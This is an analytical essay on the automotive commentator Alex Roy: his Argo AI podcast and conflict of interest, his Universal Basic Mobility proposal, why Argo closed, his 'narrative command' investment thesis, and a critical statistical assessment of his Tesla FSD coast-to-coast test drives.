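Roy's most visible work for Argo was *No Parking*, a podcast he hosted with Salesky. It probably began in late 2019, since The Rideshare Guy's *The Most Interesting Man in Mobility* described the podcast as new, along with the film *Apex*, which was released that October. Podpage describes it as "dedicated to demystifying and building trust in self-driving cars". Salesky appeared less often in the later episodes, and Roy hosted many of them alone.

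According to listings on Podchaser, the guests included a television meteorologist and the inventor of the Segway, but several episodes dealt with timelines and trust. At the end of 2020, the hosts and the automotive analyst Sam Abuelsamid discussed whether 2020 was ever going to be the "year of self-driving". The year before, Elon Musk had predicted that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. In another episode, Roy interviewed Patrick McGinty, whom he had cold-called after McGinty mentioned him in an article about automated vehicles for *The Baffler*, a left-wing magazine.

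Roy also devoted two episodes to elevators. The guests were Andreas Bernard, who wrote a cultural history of elevators, and the policy adviser Henry Greenidge, who drew lessons from the arrival of automatic ones. Elevators once had human operators, and passengers had to get used to riding without them. Passengers may come to trust driverless cars in much the same way, but the comparison works less well for people like Herzberg, because an elevator runs in a closed shaft and can't hit a passerby.

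### The conflict of interest

Roy's move to Argo created a conflict of interest, because he had spent four years as a columnist attacking self-driving companies and now one of them was paying him. In the column announcing the job, he also put Argo at the top of his "short list" of honest companies. He said it had real customers, made no promises about level 5 and did not predict the end of human driving. He had ridden in its cars and believed in its approach. He wrote that Argo had hired him because of his harsh opinions.

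The Drive defended him the same day. In *Publisher's Statement on Alex Roy's New Role at Argo AI* (2019), Andrew Perlman argued that if self-driving cars were inevitable, safety advocates and driving enthusiasts should both want someone like Roy inside the industry. Roy would keep his title and column but would have to recuse himself from "some topics". Perlman also announced that the site had hired Ed Niedermeyer, Roy's Autonocast co-host, to expand its coverage of the field. Perlman was hardly neutral, since he credited Roy with an important part in his own company's acquisition of The Drive.

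The site publicly promised disclosure and recusal, the usual remedies for a conflict of interest. But Perlman did not list the topics Roy would avoid, and they evidently did not include Argo, because by early February The Drive had published the first of Roy's "Argo AI Diaries". The piece was a joke at his own expense, so it did little harm. A more serious problem was that almost anything Roy wrote about Waymo, Cruise or Tesla now concerned one of his employer's competitors, some of which he was studying for Argo.

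*No Parking* made this worse. Roy had told Salesky that he would not do communications work, but then he co-hosted a company podcast meant to build trust in automated vehicles. He still expressed doubts in public, telling The Rideshare Guy during these years that automated vehicles would not be everywhere "in our lifetimes". But he took any criticism of Argo to Salesky in private, and listeners had no way to know what he was leaving out.

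### Universal Basic Mobility

Roy's other main idea from this period was Universal Basic Mobility, a guarantee that everyone has access to a minimum level of affordable transport. He set it out in *Forget Universal Basic Income. We Need Universal Basic Mobility*, which dates from December 2018 or earlier, before he joined Argo.

The name comes from universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Roy argued that the payment is of little use to someone who can't get to a job or a clinic. He described a "mobility underclass" in places with poor public transport, where a parent might spend four hours a day commuting. Some of these people face what he called structural immobility, in which poor transport keeps them from holding a job or using basic services and so leaves them less able to pay for better transport.

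He was much less definite about the remedy. He considered a subsidy, a tax credit and a single pass valid on every transport service, but rejected a cash payment, which he saw as a form of basic income. He did want governments to redirect subsidies from underserved routes to new kinds of service. He also opposed banning any form of transport until a replacement was guaranteed, a rule that would protect human driving as well as buses.

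The diagnosis is convincing, but the proposal leaves out the hard questions of how much transport each person is owed and who pays for it. Redirecting subsidies could also hurt the people he wanted to help if a city cuts a poor bus route and the new service proves expensive or short-lived. Roy found three earlier uses of the phrase or idea, one of which was more concrete. In a 2006 report, a Flemish transport official described municipalities where residents could take a taxi and send the bill to the public bus company if it provided no regular service.

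FAV Summit says people often call Roy the "godfather" of Universal Basic Mobility. That seems fair if it means he promoted the idea, but his essay makes clear that he didn't invent it. Oakland, Pittsburgh and Los Angeles later ran pilot programs under that name, mostly by giving poorer residents money or passes for transport.

At Argo, Roy connected the idea to driverless cars. In 2025 he recalled thinking of his mother, who could no longer look after herself, and imagining a car that would pick up a paid helper, bring the helper to her for the day and then drive the helper home. It's a good example of a service that doesn't exist today, though the helper's wages would probably cost far more than the ride.

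### Why Argo closed

Argo shut down in October 2022. When Ford reported its quarterly results on October 26, it said that Argo had been unable to attract new investors and that Ford had decided to spend its money on level 2 and level 3 systems it would develop itself. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off and that Ford wouldn't necessarily have to create the technology itself. Ford wrote down its investment in Argo by $2.7 billion.

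Roy's explanation to FISITA was that Argo "was telling the truth in an ocean of companies that were exaggerating". There is some evidence for this. In 2017, when many companies were promising driverless cars within a few years, Salesky wrote publicly that anyone who expected them to be everywhere that soon was out of touch with the state of the technology. Investors comparing Argo with a rival that promised faster results might well have preferred the rival.

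Ford and Roy agree that Argo ran short of willing investors. Ford's explanation is that the business would take too long to make money, while Roy's is that other companies' claims made an honest one look slow. Ford's explanation fits the evidence better, because funding seems to have mattered more than honesty. Cruise made bolder promises than Argo, but General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024, after one dragged a pedestrian and Cruise was not fully open with officials about it. Waymo, which Roy himself describes as methodical and cautious, survived because its parent company, Alphabet, could afford to wait.

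Argo may have hurt itself in a simpler way by telling Ford the truth about the timeline, which gave Ford a reason to leave. Ford, Argo's first big customer, was one of the companies that had exaggerated. It announced in 2016 that it would have a driverless car in commercial service by 2021.

Roy doesn't claim that honesty alone decided the outcome. He conceded that a surviving Argo would still have been in trouble against a much better-funded Waymo and against Tesla's "narrative command", his term for one company's hold over how people talk about an industry. He also thought that, besides good engineering, a robotaxi company needs depots, local allies and friends in both political parties, so that one election can't shut it out of a city where it has invested hundreds of millions of dollars. He credited Argo with going to Miami years before Waymo.

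### The industry's exaggerations

Roy traces much of the hype to a remark by Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project. In 2015, Urmson said he was working to make sure his 11-year-old son would never need a driver's license. Roy says people soon repeated this goal as a prediction, which set worldwide expectations that the industry could not meet. He called the result a financial and cultural catastrophe.

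This puts too much weight on one remark. As Roy acknowledges, Urmson was stating an aim, though in a TED talk that March he had set a deadline of four and a half years, when his son could get a license. Other executives made firmer promises independently, and they had good reason to, since a near date helped them raise money and hire engineers.

He also complains that companies never properly explained the role of remote staff. They all knew, he told FISITA, that after they removed the safety driver, people in a remote center would still watch the cars and help them when they got stuck. At first there would be many of these people, and later perhaps one for dozens of cars. But the public came to believe that a car with an empty driver's seat had no human support, so when critics drew attention to Waymo's remote staff in the Philippines, the staff looked like a guilty secret and a sign that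 the technology had failed.

Roy thinks this is unfair to Waymo, because a person who responds to a query from a stuck car is not driving it remotely. He is right about the difference, and right that the companies brought the problem on themselves. But he exempted only Tesla from the charge and named Argo among the companies at fault, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that Argo told the truth. It is also awkward for Roy, who for much of that time hosted Argo's podcast about how self-driving cars work.

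## Venture investing and the Tesla coast-to-coast tests

Roy left Argo in December 2022, and a month later he was selling advice on something he thought the company had lacked. He runs the consultancy Johnson & Roy with Joel Johnson, whom he met in 2005 while preparing for his coast-to-coast record. According to Johnson & Roy's *Just Enough Planning. Just Enough Recklessness*, the two had worked separately for clients such as General Motors and Argo before they started working together. The firm advises on positioning and public policy, and it sells a "proprietary methodology" for taking control of the narrative. Johnson & Roy's *Strategic Management Advisory* lists large carmakers, governments and trade publications among its clients.

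In May 2024 Roy co-founded New Industry Venture Capital with Patrick Hunt, who had been the 15th employee of the electric truck maker Rivian. The firm buys stakes in hardware startups at the pre-seed and seed stages, the first rounds of outside money. It looks for founders with both "operational mastery", meaning command of supply chains and manufacturing, and narrative command. Hunt specializes in the first and Roy in the second.

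The firm's website doesn't give the fund's size. Its first investment, announced as NIVC "F101", was in Extellis, a satellite-imaging company that grew out of a Duke University laboratory. NIVC contributed part of a $6.8 million round led by another firm. Duke Today's *Duke-Invented Satellite Tech Moving Closer from Lab to Orbit* (2025) reported that Extellis's satellites should capture up to 10,000 images a day, 100 times more than current systems. An investor directory, F4 Fund's *New Industry VC*, lists four more companies (Paladin Space, Skouria, Amber Industrial and Aseon) and estimates that NIVC puts in between $250,000 and $2 million per investment. The entry appears to be partly machine-written, so these details are less certain.

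Extellis drew on a decade of university research and a $2.3 million military research grant, so it illustrates Hunt's half of the thesis better than Roy's.

### Does narrative command predict success?

In September 2024, Roy argued in *Why Your Startup Needs Narrative Command* that in every new market, one company's story becomes the story of the whole market, and its competitors have to describe themselves in its terms. That company, he wrote, finds it easier to raise money, hire people and win customers, which gives it time to make its story true.

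His main example is Tesla. Elon Musk published "master plans" that gave investors a future to believe in. Tesla ignored the SAE levels and chose names that seemed easy to understand, such as Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. Its fans promoted the cars so much that Musk closed the public relations department in 2020 with no apparent harm. As proof of the idea's value, Roy pointed out that the stock market valued Tesla at about $729 billion and Toyota at about $230 billion, although Toyota sold nearly six times as many vehicles. Morgan Stanley attributed a fifth of Tesla's value to a robotaxi business that did not yet exist.

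Roy's idea of narrative command describes well how Tesla gets attention and cheap capital, but it is much less useful for picking companies that will succeed. Uber, Airbnb and SpaceX, also on his list, already dominated their markets when he wrote it. People talk about dominant companies, so these companies' fame may be a result of their success. To test the idea, he would have to identify companies with narrative command early, including those that later failed, and compare them with similar companies that lacked it. He named some younger companies, such as the robot maker Figure, but gave no date or measure by which to judge them.

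Failures don't count against the theory either. Roy told Franzen (2024), a journalist who had worked with him at Argo, that a company also needs "reality command", the ability to deliver. He said Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company Theranos collapsed, could talk, but there was nothing there. So Roy can credit the story if a company with a famous one succeeds, and conclude that the company lacked reality command if it fails. He gave the interview the day after the 2024 presidential election and used the same theory to explain Donald Trump's victory, again after he knew the result.

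Roy told Franzen that narrative command was essential to any startup's success, but Waymo fits that theory awkwardly. He thought Tesla had narrative command in self-driving while Waymo had the better product. Vanity Fair quoted him calling Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, "the un-Elon" because she thinks the technology shouldn't need promoting. Waymo was by then providing at least 250,000 paid driverless rides a week. But it has Alphabet's money and doesn't need to win over investors as a startup does. This suggests a narrower version of the theory, in which a compelling story helps a company survive until it has results to show. That is plausible but fairly close to what most investors already believe.

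In 2018 Roy wrote that people were dying because they misunderstood terms like "self-driving", but by 2024 he was holding up Tesla's names as a model. He wrote that it didn't matter whether the public's inferences were accurate, "only that they are perceived to be". He was describing a tactic and didn't say it was honest, but he was also offering to help startups achieve the same dominance, and he didn't discuss what happens when a driver believes what the name implies.

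He now comments on a sector in which he invests. He told Franzen that he had made more than 50 angel investments (personal investments in young companies) and that NIVC's field includes autonomous vehicles. In a podcast from the investment bank TD Cowen (2026), he assessed the leading robotaxi companies and said that trucking and construction also interested him as an investor. His investment in a satellite company gives him no obvious stake in the contest between Tesla and Waymo, but without a list of his other investments and his consulting clients, his audience can't tell where he does have a stake.

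### From Autopilot to Full Self-Driving

In 2015, Roy, Carl Reese and Deena Mastracci drove a Tesla Model S from Los Angeles to New York in 57 hours and 48 minutes, using Autopilot. In August 2016, Roy, Warren Ahner and Franz Aliquo made the crossing in 55 hours, with Autopilot engaged for 97.7 percent of the trip. Two months later, Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but Tesla missed that deadline. On the last day of 2017, Roy and Dan Zorrilla finished a crossing in a Model 3 in 50 hours and 16 minutes, a record for an electric car.

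Seven years later Roy began testing how far Tesla still was from self-driving. In Roy (2024), *We Set The First Tesla FSD Cannonball Run Record*, he complained that fans and critics judged FSD (Supervised) by videos from a single neighborhood, although Tesla wanted it to work everywhere. A Cannonball run would test it by day and night, in cities and on highways, and in whatever weather occurred on the route. He called it "the Nurburgring of autonomy", after the German track where carmakers compete for lap times.

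Under Roy's rules, the car could stop only for charging or repairs. The driver had to engage FSD as early as possible, take over only for a critical safety problem or a serious navigation error, and re-engage it as soon as it was safe. The people on board could change the route or the maximum speed. Roy banned devices that falsely signal that the driver's hands are on the wheel, and he wanted the driver to keep at least one hand on or near it. He classified disengagements as charging, safety, navigation or involuntary, the last meaning that the system shut itself off.

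| Drive | FSD version | Miles | Time | Engagement rate | Disengagements, excluding charging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, December 2024 | 12.5.6.4 | 2,833 | 45:36 | 98.52% | 11 |
| Second, December 2024 | 13.2.2 | 1,997 | Abandoned | 99.51% | 6 |
| Third | Unclear | No report | No report | No report | No report |
| Fourth, January 2026 | 14.2.2.3 | 3,081 | 58:22 | 100%, by Roy's account | 1, accidental |

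Roy's co-driver on the first drive was C. Fox, a former Porsche executive. FSD disengaged 32 times, but 21 of those were for charging stops, which later versions could handle themselves. Of the 11 left to compare with later drives, seven were for safety, two were for navigation and two were involuntary. Seven safety takeovers in 2,833 miles is about one every 400 miles, which is close to other drivers' experience. A crowd-sourced tracker described by Fortune (2025) showed a critical disengagement about every 340 miles in July 2025.

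The engagement rate, which Roy treated as equally important, is a poor measure on this route. His friend Jay Roberts had recently crossed in a Toyota Prius with an add-on device from Comma.ai that can't drive on city streets, and it was engaged for 98.4 percent of the trip. Autopilot had reached 97.7 percent eight years earlier. Nearly all of a Cannonball run is on highways, so any system that can follow a highway scores close to 100 percent, however badly it handles the rest.

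### The drives that went badly

Roy set out on the second drive on December 25, 2024, with Joel Johnson, knowing that a severe storm lay across the last third of the route. The new software could drive into and out of charging stations, and it was better at handling trucks that drifted into the car's lane. But it shut itself off twice in clear, simple conditions and needed a reboot each time. When the car reached severe weather in Indiana, FSD disengaged so often that Roy abandoned the test 836 miles from the finish.

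In his report *Tesla FSD Cannonball Run 002*, Roy warned readers not to trust the 99.51 percent engagement rate, which looked like progress, because it would probably have fallen below 70 percent over the full distance. That is roughly the rate if FSD had driven none of the remaining miles.

He was less successful in explaining the failure. He was confident that the cameras, not the software, were the bottleneck, and he expected moderate rain or snow to remain the limit for unsupervised driving in cars with that generation of hardware. Thirteen months later, a car with the same generation of hardware and newer software drove through snow.

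Roy promised a March 2025 report on a third drive but doesn't seem to have published one. He later told FISITA that the drive was "not good at all". The electric-vehicle news site EVXL (2026) credits him with a run in early 2025 that needed only 5 minutes and 20 seconds of human input, which is hard to reconcile with his own memory. He also told FISITA that the second drive had 21 disengagements, while his written report has 14, so his memory isn't reliable on every detail. The missing report matters because he set out to measure the rate of improvement and has left out a bad result.

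### Los Angeles to New York without an intervention

Roy, Ahner and Paul Pham left Redondo Beach on January 20, 2026, and reached Manhattan two days later. *A Tesla Actually Drove Itself from Los Angeles to New York* (Hurd, 2026) reports that the Model S covered 3,081 miles in 58 hours and 22 minutes, including 10 hours and 11 minutes of charging. The average speed Hurd gives, 64 mph, excludes charging. Over the whole trip the average was about 53 mph, compared with 62 mph on the first FSD drive.

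Nobody took over from the software on purpose. The only disengagement Hurd reported happened when Roy accidentally grabbed the wheel while telling a story about failing Argo's safety-driver training.

Snow caused most of the trouble. On a slushy mountain road in Pennsylvania, the car kept going at 50 mph even after Roy selected its slowest driving mode, and the team had it pull over. The rear camera also got dirty or iced over after about two hours of driving, and then the car would not back into a charging stall. The team sent it to a spot near the charger, where one of them got out and wiped the camera before the others re-engaged FSD.

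Pham got out at a truck stop in Breezewood, Pennsylvania, and the car followed the trucks back onto the interstate without him. Taking the wheel would have ended the record attempt, so Roy and Ahner phoned Pham and told him to find shelter. They rode about 40 minutes east, charged the car and rode back to collect him.

These problems make "zero interventions" less impressive than it sounds. Roy told FISITA that his route changes slowed the trip so much that the car would have arrived eight hours sooner if it had traveled empty, with people waiting at the charging stations to plug it in. But those people would also have had to clean its cameras.

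There is also some doubt about the count of disengagements. Under Roy's rule for this drive, an involuntary disengagement would void the record. In May 2026, on Infinite Future's *Alex Roy on Autonomous Driving, AI, and the Future of Human Mobility*, he said that the car had shown its red take-over warning once, while backing into a charger. The car was standing still, so the team waited, and after about 45 seconds it continued by itself. The incident was harmless, but Roy described it as an involuntary disengagement, which would void the record under a strict reading of his rule.

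A more serious weakness is that the rules rewarded the team for not taking over. In 2024 Roy had written that some developers "courted disaster" by giving test drivers that incentive. On the first drive a takeover only added one to the total, but in 2026 a single takeover would have ended the attempt. He left ahead of a major winter storm because he knew others were planning the same drive, and he admitted that doing so could have been very dangerous. He has also become more relaxed about supervising the car in everyday driving. He told FISITA that he sometimes looks at his phone in the daytime, and that one pair of his sunglasses stops the car's camera from seeing his eyes.

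David Moss crossed the country this way before Roy did. In December 2025 he rode 2,732 miles from Los Angeles to Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, in a Model 3, according to BGR's *A Tesla Drove Across The US Without Human Influence In Record Time*. Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) gives his time as 2 days and 20 hours, with no interventions. Roy gave Moss full credit but described Moss's route as 30 percent shorter than the Cannonball route. It was only 11 percent shorter than Roy's own drive and 4 percent shorter than Roy's 2024 baseline.

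In May 2026 a team led by Dan Burkland said it had driven from Manhattan to Redondo Beach in 49 hours and 55 minutes with no disengagements, even at chargers. When EVXL reported the claim, the team had published photographs but not its tracking data or full video. Roy accepted the result later that month and attributed most of the difference between their times to clear weather. After his own drive, he had predicted that someone would soon beat his time by eight to ten hours, and Burkland's team beat it by 8 hours and 27 minutes.

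### What 3,081 miles can prove

In 2024 Roy wrote that an engagement rate of 100 percent would mean driverless coast-to-coast travel was possible. One successful drive can't establish that. Suppose FSD needs a takeover *r* times per mile on average. The chance of driving 3,081 miles without one is then *e* to the power of −3,081*r*, which falls to 5 percent when *r* is about 3/3,081, or about one takeover every 1,000 miles. A single drive with no takeovers can therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates worse than that.

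By comparison, the United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. Most takeovers don't prevent a death, so takeover and death rates aren't directly comparable, but the gap is enormous. To show with the same confidence that a car kills no more than one person per 100 million miles, Tesla would need about 300 million miles without a death, or nearly 100,000 of Roy's crossings. Moss's longer streak hardly changes this. BASENOR's *FSD Supervised's Cannonball Milestone*, a vendor's blog post, put it at more than 20,000 miles without a takeover, which would rule out only a takeover rate worse than about one every 6,700 miles. Even that is too generous, because Moss's streak drew attention for being so long.

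The drive is better evidence that FSD has improved. At the rate of the first test, Roy would have had about 12 disengagements over the longer distance, and the chance of having none would be less than one in 100,000. Part of that difference must come from his greater reluctance to take over. That reluctance doesn't affect involuntary disengagements, but the first test had only two. At that rate, the chance of having none on this drive was about one in nine, so luck could explain that part of the result. Still, the car got through snow on a route where it had failed in rain a year earlier, and reluctance to take over can't explain that.

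The Model S is still not driverless. Roy told FISITA that it remains a level 2 car, although it feels very much like level 4, and it still fails Roy's Razor. According to EVXL, federal regulators were still investigating 2.88 million vehicles with FSD when Burkland's team made its claim.

### Tesla and Waymo

Roy told TD Cowen, "Tesla will get there. Waymo is already there." He thought Waymo could probably take a passenger across the country today in good weather, and that it hasn't done so because the publicity wouldn't be worth the cost.

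Tesla has to make cameras alone as safe as Waymo's mix of sensors, while Waymo has to make its equipment cheap and small enough for private cars. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) described how Waymo had moved from many specialized AI models to fewer, larger ones, and how Tesla and others had gone further in that direction. Waymo considers it dangerous to rely entirely on one large network, because engineers can't easily check how it reaches a decision. ArenaEV reported that Waymo's cars therefore carry a separate system that overrides any command likely to break traffic law or cause a collision.

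Roy expects cars that rely only on cameras to become safe enough for driverless operation, though possibly many years after cars with more sensors. He also told FISITA that Tesla's public data don't yet show safety equal to Waymo's, and he is right about the data. Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard reports 99 percent fewer minor collisions during highway lane changes with FSD (Supervised) than in Teslas that people drove manually with active safety features. But that figure measures the software and a supervising driver together, so it can't show how often the software would have crashed alone, which the operator of a driverless service has to know.

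His confidence that Tesla will eventually succeed has less support. His own drives show improvement, but not how far it will go, and his report on the first one relied on the maxim that "the success rate of almost all technology is 100%" over a long enough period. That maxim sets no date, so it can't be proved wrong, and timing matters a great deal for Tesla and Waymo. Roy himself thinks that Waymo needs to sell shares to the public before people come to see Tesla as equally safe, and that either company could lose to suppliers such as Mobileye and Wayve if those suppliers get driverless systems into other manufacturers' cars first.
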